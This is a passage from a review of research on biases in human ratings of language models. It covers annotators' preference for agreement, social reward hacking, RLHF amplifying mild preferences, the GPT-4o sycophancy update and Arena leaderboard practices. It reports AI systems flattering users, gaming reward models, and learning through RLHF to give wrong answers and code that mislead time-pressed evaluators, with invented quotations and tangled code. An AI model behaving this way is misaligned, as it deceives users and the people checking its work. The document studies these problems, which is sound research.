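Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference for agreement weak, and argue that this undermines the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally like agreement. The margins look small partly because many pairs of responses were equally agreeable. Excluding those ties, annotators preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The responses also differed in other ways, so agreement may not have caused the preference.

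Whether the preference is a bias depends on the claims behind it. These are some of the margins for particular kinds of claim, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
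| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The pattern in HH-RLHF is mostly reassuring, because annotators favoured agreement most when the user was right and only slightly when the user made an invalid moral claim. Annotators in Community Alignment leaned towards the response that challenged such claims.

Chatbot Arena fits the reassuring account less well. The largest margin in the published breakdown is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims, which resemble the situations in the experiments on personal conflicts. The figure is uncertain because the paper reports only that each category contains more than 100 comparisons. With barely 100, and about half of them ties, the 95% interval would extend about 13 points either side of the margin and still be well above zero. Arena's margin also rose from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot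 did, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

Part of the difference may come from how each project collected its judgements. Arena's voters write their own prompts and choose the answer they like. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the HH-RLHF crowd workers chose as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment may have encouraged annotators to think more explicitly about values. This fits the idea that people find affirmation more attractive when they have a personal stake, but the data sets also differ in their prompts, models and annotators.

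A language model sorted the claims, and its judgement is most debatable for moral claims. In a check on 299 examples, the model agreed with the majority of three human annotators 92% of the time on whether a response was inappropriately agreeable. In all 24 disagreements, the model was stricter than the majority. Grading with two other models gave the same direction of preference in the three data sets.

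*ELEPHANT* also reports small differences. In three preference data sets, 38% of the preferred responses to requests for advice offered emotional validation, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. In HH-RLHF, the figures were 5% and 4%.

The experiments and the preference data are compatible because they cover different kinds of comparison. The experiments used personal conflicts, where a reply has to take a side, and compared approval with disapproval. Everyday comparisons often contain no claim to agree or disagree with, and when they do, both responses frequently treat it the same way. Together, the results suggest that affirmation sways people's judgements substantially on a limited range of prompts but only a little on average. It might therefore change a ranking based on personal advice a good deal without much changing an overall ranking of models.

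A small average effect can still matter for training. If most users in a data set are right, annotators who prefer responses that agree with the user usually choose well. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a model trained on those choices may learn to associate agreement itself with reward, and then agree with users who are wrong.

### Social reward hacking

Kirk and colleagues call the wider problem social reward hacking, which they define as "the use of social and relational cues by an AI" to shape people's preferences and perceptions so that the system gains short-term rewards at the expense of people's long-term psychological well-being. Their examples of short-term rewards include longer conversations, the disclosure of personal information and positive ratings. The concept combines social engineering, in which scammers win people's trust to get money or information from them,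 with reward hacking, a term from AI safety research for when a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over vases so that it can clean up more mess.

The definition does not require intent. Flattery can be a by-product of training a model to maximise approval, as may have happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Kirk and colleagues think the problem may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can recognise and guard against a deliberate attack.

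The shorter phrase "social hacking" does not seem to be an established term in research on model evaluation. It is a convenient name for winning an annotator's approval through persuasion, charm or flattery instead of a better answer. It is broader than social reward hacking in one respect, because it includes persuasion that does not depend on a social bond, such as the falsehoods that misled some of the crowd workers in 2023. The term also does not specify who is harmed. A contractor who rewards a flattering answer may lose nothing, while the people who later use a model trained on that judgement receive worse advice.

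The live conversations about real conflicts come closest to demonstrating social reward hacking. The sycophantic model received better ratings and left people less willing to repair a relationship. But the researchers measured intentions at the end of a single conversation, and a participant who felt defensive that day might still have apologised a week later. Showing long-term harm would require following the same people over time. Kirk and colleagues observe that much of what researchers know about how people respond to computers, from the experiments of the 1990s to recent preference datasets, comes from single sessions.

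## What happens when models are optimised for human approval

People's preference for flattery, length or a confident tone usually decides only a small share of comparisons in ordinary data. Developers can magnify the effect if they use the comparisons to train a model to give answers that a reward model scores highly, or if they build several variants and release the one that voters like best. A preference that swayed a few votes in a hundred can then affect most of the model's answers.

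### How training magnifies a small preference

RLHF usually balances two aims. Developers want answers with a high reward, but they also want the model to stay close to the one they started with, because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, give the usual formula for the quantity that training tries to maximise:

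J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and answers. KL measures how far the trained model's probabilities, π, have moved from the starting model's, π_ref. The number β sets the penalty for moving. A standard result gives the probabilities that maximise J:

π(y given x) is proportional to π_ref(y given x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

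Suppose the starting model gives a confident and a cautious version of the same answer equally often, and the reward model scores the confident one 0.28 higher, the gap that matches a 57% preference among annotators. If the penalty weight β is 1, the odds of the confident version become exp(0.28), or 1.32 to 1, so the trained model gives it 57% of the time, matching the annotators. If β is 0.1, the odds become exp(2.8), or about 16 to 1, and the share rises to 94%. At 0.05 it is 99.6%. The annotators' preference is equally mild in all three cases, but when the penalty is small, training turns it into a near-uniform choice of the higher-scoring version.

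*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites work by Gao and colleagues showing that training against an imperfect reward model can make a model worse at what the reward was meant to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The paper also cites evidence of the same problem in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

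### Traits that accompany good answers

Training can spread an unwanted trait even if annotators do not like it. A comparison records which answer someone preferred but not why, so a reward model may learn to reward an irrelevant trait, such as jargon, that the better answers share.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately built an extreme case. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not, about equally often. GPT-4.1, in place of the annotators, ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst.

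In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, compared with 0.1% where only the rejected answer did. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word 79.4% of the time, so it did not favour the word itself. Human annotators who followed the same procedure produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%.

The reward model trained on these pairs did favour the word, scoring the version that mentioned AI higher in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs. The researchers then optimised the language model in three ways. Two of them changed the model itself: proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Both raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to 100%. The third, best-of-N sampling, leaves the model unchanged. It generates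 several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With 16 answers to choose from, the share rose from 20% to 60%.

An accidental link between quality and some irrelevant trait would usually be weaker than this. Best-of-16 sampling raised the word's share from 11.0% to 33.2% when the answers with the word were only slightly better, and did not raise it when they were no better. Hahm and colleagues also trained two ordinary models, which had no such link, with reward models built from the skewed comparisons. The word's share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These smaller increases are a better guide to what might happen by accident, although the comparisons still came from the specially built model.

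Correcting the problem afterwards limited how much the models improved. Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, InfoRM and RRM, kept the word to at most 59% and 67% of answers, respectively, under PPO. But their models won only 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model, while a method that let the word spread to every answer won over 90%. The word and answer quality were correlated in the data, so methods that suppressed the word also lost some of the quality.

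### Approval without accuracy

A more serious possibility is that training makes wrong answers more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by comparing models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known correct answers.

One task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 evaluators on the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

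The other task came from APPS, a set of programming problems. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to its questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded each program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this reward and evaluators' judgements was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' judgements.

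| Result | QuALITY, task judgements | QuALITY, Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so most of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With the reward model based on task judgements, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

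Carelessness does not explain why evaluators made more errors after the model was trained. On QuALITY, they used their full three minutes both before and after training. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The increase in errors was also widespread, affecting between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up.

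The evaluators' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. Before training, the model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more relevant. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer separate functions and more complicated branches. Evaluators who could not follow the code had to rely on their own tests, and faulty programs often passed all of them. In one example, a program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

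As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on this work and found faults in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), they report that the reward models for QuALITY received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but never the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

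The language model did not receive enough of the passage either. The code cut its input to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it answered no in 86 to 88% of cases. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, which left training with almost nothing to improve except the model's arguments.

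They then gave both models the full passage. This required a language model that could read longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. They also had it reason before answering. With the reward model based on Arena votes, accuracy now rose during training from 49% to 72%, or from 36% to 70% according to an appendix.

The original authors replied that they had left the information out deliberately. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long text either, and that human judges in earlier experiments had not seen the whole story. They added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software. Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier judges had other information, and that the paper did not disclose these conditions. An appendix to the paper does list the reward models' inputs, which do not include the passage, but a reader could easily miss this.

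The critique reports retraining the model in only one of the three set-ups and includes no study with people. For programming, it reports that the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but it does not test whether this affected the results.

They also attribute the original pattern in QuALITY entirely to the missing text, but one of their own tests contradicts this. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to guessing, yet they no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as reward rising while accuracy falls. So the change of model or the instruction to reason first must also have mattered. Their definition also excludes a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat. Such a model may still be growing more persuasive, and only human evaluators could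 have shown whether it was.

The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF produced the effect, at least for QuALITY. Training can improve accuracy when the reward model can check answers and the language model has the information to get them right. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the full passage and still accepted more wrong answers after the model's training. The results therefore remain good evidence that arguments optimised for a reward model that cannot check facts will also mislead people who could check them but have little time. The experiment does not show how often commercial training resembles those conditions.

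### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval can mislead people, and note that this has already happened in commercial products that learned from users' feedback. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Within days it was clear that the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

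According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had given it to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response. A trial that measures whether users like a model is unlikely to detect sycophancy.

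This case does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it has not published a comparison in which only the new reward signal changed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when trials with users look good.

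GPT-4o flattered the same users who rated its answers. Paid annotators are often not the people being flattered, so the case is better evidence about feedback from users than about RLHF in general.

### A special version for the leaderboard

Developers can also optimise for approval by choosing which model to submit to a public vote. The best-known example is Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Meta's announcement, reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, credited "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1,417 on Arena. The version that developers could download was a different one.

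Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted than usual, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when Arena tested it.

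Meta had not clearly broken a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". Meta said it routinely tried out different versions. But according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, told the Financial Times as he left the company that the results "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

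The contrast between the two versions is consistent with experimental findings on length and formatting, but it does not measure the effect of style, because the versions may also have differed in answer quality.

### Private testing and luck

The episode drew attention to how many versions developers tested on Arena before a release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled contests between January and March 2025 and identified 27 unreleased models from Meta and 10 from Google. A developer could test all its variants under false names, then release the one with the highest score and keep the other scores private.

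Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and believed that Arena was showing them to voters too rarely. They disclose this and say it prompted the study.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are identical. Each measured score is the variant's true strength plus some random error, and the variant with the highest score probably had an error in its favour. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score among 10 equal variants will be 1.54 standard errors too high on average. The next table converts this to points, assuming a standard error of 11.

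| Variants tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Expected excess, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

The 11 points come from an experiment by Singh and colleagues, who submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies received 1,052 and 1,069 points, each with a confidence interval of about 21 points on either side. Four other models ranked between the two copies, which shows how much luck can matter where scores are close. The 17-point gap is unsurprising, because it is only slightly more than one standard error of the difference between the two scores.

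Arena made the same objection in its reply, noting that the intervals overlap. It also disputed the size of the advantage, estimating that testing 50 variants adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes and that the gain disappears as new votes come in. The 11-point estimate is plausible. For a model with 3,000 decisive votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, which would make the expected gain about 14 points.

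*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger figures from a simulation. Testing 10 variants adds about 100 points in one passage, while testing 20 adds about 50 in another. These gains would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. Arena complained that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. That spread is also far wider than the random error after a few thousand votes, so most of the simulated gain comes from real differences between the variants.

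The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues described private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. According to Arena, the policy had been public since March 2024, any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in the first months of 2025. Arena also said that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, replied that this misses the point, because the developer can see the scores before deciding which variant to release. He suggested that the leaderboard state how many variants a developer had tried.

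Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and to limit each developer to about three private variants at a time. Arena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected another 2,000 votes. If Arena adds the new votes to the old ones, the effect of luck on the score shrinks only gradually. A score based on 2,000 votes from before the release and 2,000 from after it would keep about half of the original error.

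### What fresh votes leave in place

New votes cannot remove an advantage that comes from suiting voters' tastes, because the new voters mostly share those tastes. Suppose a developer tests 10 variants that are equally accurate and useful, but differences in style give their true Arena scores a standard deviation of 15 points. If random error has a standard deviation of 11 points, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(15² + 11²), or 18.6 points. The best of the 10 will then score on average 1.54 × 18.6, or about 29 points, above the mean. Each source contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance, so about 10 points are luck and will fade with new votes, while the 19 that come from style will remain.

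Singh and colleagues also submitted two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each of which had done slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. The variants scored 1,059 and 1,097 points. The 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so chance alone is a less likely explanation than it was for the identical copies. Whether the winner gave better answers or just more appealing ones cannot be determined from the votes.

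In its reply, Arena argued that any sizeable gain must come from "substantial model improvements" and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is true if "best" means the model that voters prefer, but a developer who wants the most accurate model needs other evidence.

Private testing can also supply training data, because a developer receives the prompts that voters send to its models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of Arena's prompts that it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To estimate the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. Against a fixed opponent, the version with no Arena data won 23.5%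 of the time, the version with 30% won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, respectively.

The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the gains are specific to Arena. Arena objected that a fixed set of prompts with a language model as judge is not the same as its live vote. A more ordinary explanation for the contrast is that practice in answering users' questions could make a model better at answering them without adding to the general knowledge that MMLU tests. The experiment shows that Arena's data helps a model with prompts like Arena's, but not whether the answers became more useful or only more appealing to the judge.

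### How often voters pick the worse answer

Optimising for votes does most harm when votes don't reflect quality. Surge AI reports that it reviewed 500 votes on Arena and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so that voter chose the wrong answer.

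Surge sells annotation by experts, so it benefits if customers distrust volunteers. It does not explain how it picked the 500 votes, who reviewed them, or whether the reviewers knew which answer each voter had chosen. It also gives no evidence for its claim that voters spend two seconds on an answer.

The meaning of the 52% depends on details that Surge leaves out. If reviewers and voters both had to choose one of two answers, a coin toss would disagree with the reviewer 50% of the time, so Arena's votes would contain almost no information about quality. That is hard to reconcile with the good agreement that Chiang and colleagues found between experts and the crowd, although they built the site and had their own interest in the result. If ties and "both are bad" also counted as choices, two careful people could often disagree, for example when one calls a tie and the other slightly prefers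 one answer.

A second reviewer for each pair would have shown how often Surge's experts disagreed with one another. Their 52% disagreement with voters would be weak evidence of careless voting if they also disagreed among themselves on 40% of the pairs, but strong evidence against the leaderboard if they almost always agreed.

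## Story, source labels and the wording of the question

Annotators can find a claim more or less credible depending on how it is told in an answer, and can rate the answer higher or lower depending on who they think wrote it. Both are narrative effects, in which a story told in the output or about it changes people's judgement. The task can also change judgements, for instance when researchers ask a different question about the same answer.

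### One claim told in six ways

In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) built FrameRef, a large collection of factual claims in several wordings, to study framing inside a text. A language model rewrote each claim in five ways: by appealing to an unnamed authority, presenting the claim as widely agreed, using emotional language, using sensational language, and giving it an air of prestige. A second model checked that each new version still made the same claim.

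The researchers tested people on 40 claims, half of them false, using all six versions of each claim, including the original. Each of the 120 participants on Prolific judged 20 claims and never saw two versions of the same one. Without looking anything up, they decided whether each claim was accurate, then rated their confidence and their familiarity with the topic from 1 to 5.

Participants accepted 70% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones. Their acceptance of false claims varied with the framing (p = 0.038), while the variation for true claims could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). De Lima and colleagues conclude that framing mainly affects whether people accept false claims.

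Framing was weakly associated with judgements of both false and true claims, and the two results are closer than the p-values suggest. Cramér's V, a measure of association from 0 to 1, is 0.10 for false claims and 0.08 for true ones when calculated from the published test statistics. The tests also treat all 2,400 judgements as independent, although each person made 20 of them, so the p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

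On unfamiliar topics, participants accepted false claims about half the time in every version. On topics they rated 4 or 5 for familiarity, they accepted false claims in the original wording 66% of the time. They also accepted the emotional and prestige versions significantly more than half the time. The result for the version claiming wide agreement was borderline, and acceptance of the authoritative and sensational versions did not differ reliably from 50%. These tests compare each version with 50%, not with the original wording, so they do not show that emotion or prestige made false claims more believable. Average confidence in judging these false claims ranged from 4.12 for the sensational versions to 4.59 for the emotional ones, and was 4.46 for the original wording.

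The familiarity ratings are also hard to interpret because participants gave them after deciding whether the claim was accurate. Accepting a claim may have made the topic feel more familiar.

One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to change only the framing of a claim. The original claim is that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas. The emotional version calls Texas "the birthplace of the legendary blues guitarist" and leaves out Dallas. If the original had named the wrong Texan city, it would have been false, but the emotional version would still have been true.

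Emotion seems to have a clearer effect on how people judge arguments. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models add emotional appeals to fallacious arguments while keeping their logical structure. People's F1 score for detecting the fallacies, which combines the share of fallacies they found with the share of their reported fallacies that were correct, fell by 14.5% on average. They detected fallacies better when they perceived enjoyment in an argument than when they perceived fear or sadness, but they rated arguments as more convincing when they perceived any of the three.

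### Human and AI labels

Researchers can test the effect of a source label by showing everyone the same text and changing only the stated author. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) tested this in an early experiment, *Human Bias in the Face of AI*. Without labels, raters could not tell human from AI writing. With labels, they favoured text marked "Human Generated" by more than 30% on the paper's preference score, even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

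*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. Each of the 556 participants saw five pairs and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the named style. One group saw no source labels, one saw correct labels and one saw the labels reversed.

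Participants chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with reversed labels, a range of 13.7 percentage points. On Arena's scale, correct labels would have lowered GPT-4's rating by about 52 points compared with no labels, and reversed labels would have raised it by about 44.

Some of that shift may be due to Queneau's reputation rather than to human authorship in general, because the labels contrasted a celebrated author with a piece of software. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a similar effect, but only with language models as judges. The same problem affects *Beauty Is Human* (2026), in which participants rated poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale when told that named poets, rather than an AI program, had written them.

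In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) avoided famous names in their labels. They divided 505 people into five groups and showed them 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. Each group saw either the same label on every comment or no labels. Participants rated each comment's logic from 1 to 5 and later answered questions about how much they trusted the commenter.

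| Label on the comments | Logic of comments with a fallacy | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Comments without a fallacy scored about 3.84 whatever the label. A fallacy lowered the score of an unlabelled comment by about 1.4 points, but that of a comment with a human label by only about 0.5. Participants in the two groups whose labels put the human first also finished about three minutes sooner, which fits the researchers' explanation that a reassuring label made people read less critically.

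The human label raised ratings compared with no label, but the AI label did not lower them. Readers may no longer assume that people write comments on the news, because if they did, the human label would have given them no new information. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), only 39% of people who read an unlabelled policy message thought that a human had written it.

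### When labels make no difference

The experiment by Gallegos and colleagues is also the strongest evidence against a general label effect. They showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some read that it was a human policy expert, and the rest received no information about the author.

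The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was about 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that chance could explain (95% interval from 2.9 smaller to 0.8 larger). But the interval is wide enough that the AI label could have removed almost a third of the messages' effect. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was. Disbelief in the labels cannot account for the lack of significant differences, since 94.6% of the AI group and 89.3% of the human group believed their label.

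*Know Your Author* (2026), a preregistered study of short fiction, also found no reliable effect of source labels. Stories labelled as human-written averaged 4.72, those labelled as AI-written 4.52 and unlabelled stories 4.37. The published statistics imply about 250 participants, or 85 in each group. At that size, the 95% interval for the difference between the human and AI labels runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.6, so a modest preference for human authors remains possible.

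A trusted label may matter when it leads readers to overlook a fault, which would reconcile the results. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, the labels changed ratings only for comments that contained a fallacy. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in their messages and prompted the model to use evidence, so readers had fewer faults to overlook. Testing this explanation would require policy messages with and without errors under each label.

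The explanation does not extend easily to literature, where a reader may value a poem partly because a person wrote it. The difference there may come from the labels, since the experiments with clear effects named admired authors.

Source labels can also influence language models that act as judges. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that four models agreed less with the same statements when the stated author was "a person from China". Agreement fell most for DeepSeek's model.

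### Model names and ratings

An annotator who compares two models usually knows that neither answer was written by a human, but each model's name and reputation could still influence the choice. Few experiments have tested this with people. Experiments that put different model names on the same answers, such as *Value Leakage* (2026), have mostly used other models as judges.

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, come close to such a test with people. They offered users a choice between two models with the same invented name. One had five stars for performance and a poor energy rating, and the other three stars and a good energy rating. GPT-4o mini produced the answers for both.

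Among the 173 participants who saw the energy ratings, the 105 who picked the five-star model reported a median satisfaction of 6.00, compared with 5.33 for the 68 who picked the three-star model. Median quality scores were 5.33 and 5.00. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, meaning people who expected less also experienced less. However, participants chose their own model, so the groups may have differed from the start. For example, people who give up performance to save energy may be harder to please. Assigning the models at random would have settled this.

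Arena hides model names until after the vote, but voters can still guess who wrote an answer. *Beauty Is Human* suggests that such guesses are associated with large differences in ratings. Among participants who knew nothing about the authors, poems that a person thought were human-written scored 0.89 points higher than poems the same person thought were AI-written, after adjusting for differences between the poems. This gap is about as large as the effect of the explicit label.

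The participants' guesses about who wrote a poem may not have caused their ratings, though. They rated the AI's poems higher than the human ones (5.30 against 4.18) and judged 61% of the AI's poems to be human work, compared with 55% of the poems humans had written. This pattern would also arise if people liked a poem first and then assumed a human had written it.

### One chatbot with three motives

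Annotators may also hear about a system's purpose before they use it. Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, told users of a mental health chatbot that it had caring, manipulative or no motives. The chatbot ran on GPT-3 for 160 participants and on ELIZA, a much simpler rule-based program, for another 150. After the conversation, participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales.

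| What participants were told | GPT-3: trustworthy | GPT-3: empathetic | GPT-3: gave effective advice | ELIZA: trustworthy | ELIZA: empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring motives | 5.13 | 5.24 | 4.52 | 1.83 | 1.96 |
| No motives | 4.59 | 4.15 | 3.65 | 1.88 | 1.49 |
| Manipulative motives | 3.81 | 3.88 | 3.58 | 2.02 | 1.62 |

With GPT-3, participants told that the chatbot was caring rated its empathy more than a point higher than those told it had no motives. Participants told that it was manipulative trusted it less but rated its advice about the same. Most of them seem not to have believed the description, since only 24% came to see the chatbot as malicious, according to Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023).

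The stories made no significant difference to these ratings with ELIZA. In an interview with ASU News, Pataranutaporn said the effect was stronger in a more sophisticated system that behaved more like a human. A simpler possibility is that ELIZA's answers were too poor for any story to improve its ratings. Participants strongly agreed that it often said things that made no sense, with average scores above 6 in every group.

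The label experiments held the text constant, but in this one each participant had a live conversation, and what they believed about the chatbot could affect what they wrote to it. When participants came to see the GPT-3 chatbot as manipulative, their messages became more negative as the conversation went on, and so did its replies. Some of them may therefore have been rating a worse conversation, so expectations can affect a chatbot's answers as well as how people judge them.

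No one seems to have published a direct replication with a current model. A related study, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), found that an "AI-assisted" label made people expect more of a familiar system without improving the results they achieved. It also cites earlier work in which negative descriptions of a sham AI did not lower expectations, which resembles the weak response to the manipulative story.

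### The question put to annotators

Whether a label has an effect can depend on what researchers ask. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 people judged advice from humans and from a language model, labelled as coming from one or the other. An AI label lowered ratings for emotional empathy (sharing someone's feelings) from 3.41 to 3.08, but had no significant effect on ratings for cognitive empathy (understanding those feelings). The second result had a p-value of 0.04, which meets the usual 0.05 threshold but not the paper's stricter one, so the two results differ only in degree.

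Readers who gave the lower rating for emotional empathy were not necessarily biased, because the question is partly about the author. Someone may find a text kind and perceptive but doubt that a machine shares anyone's feelings. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar result, in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated the source as less competent but did not rate the advice as worse.

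The form of a question can also affect judgements. In the FrameRef study, participants answered yes to "is this accurate?" for 63% of the claims, although only half were true. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes, may explain some of the extra yes answers. But nobody in the study judged whether the same claims were *inaccurate*, so the size of the effect is unknown. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem because neither answer corresponds to "yes".

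These examples compare different questions or use a single wording. Asking annotators the same question about model outputs in two wordings would measure the effect of wording directly, but such experiments are rare.

### Answer order and earlier items

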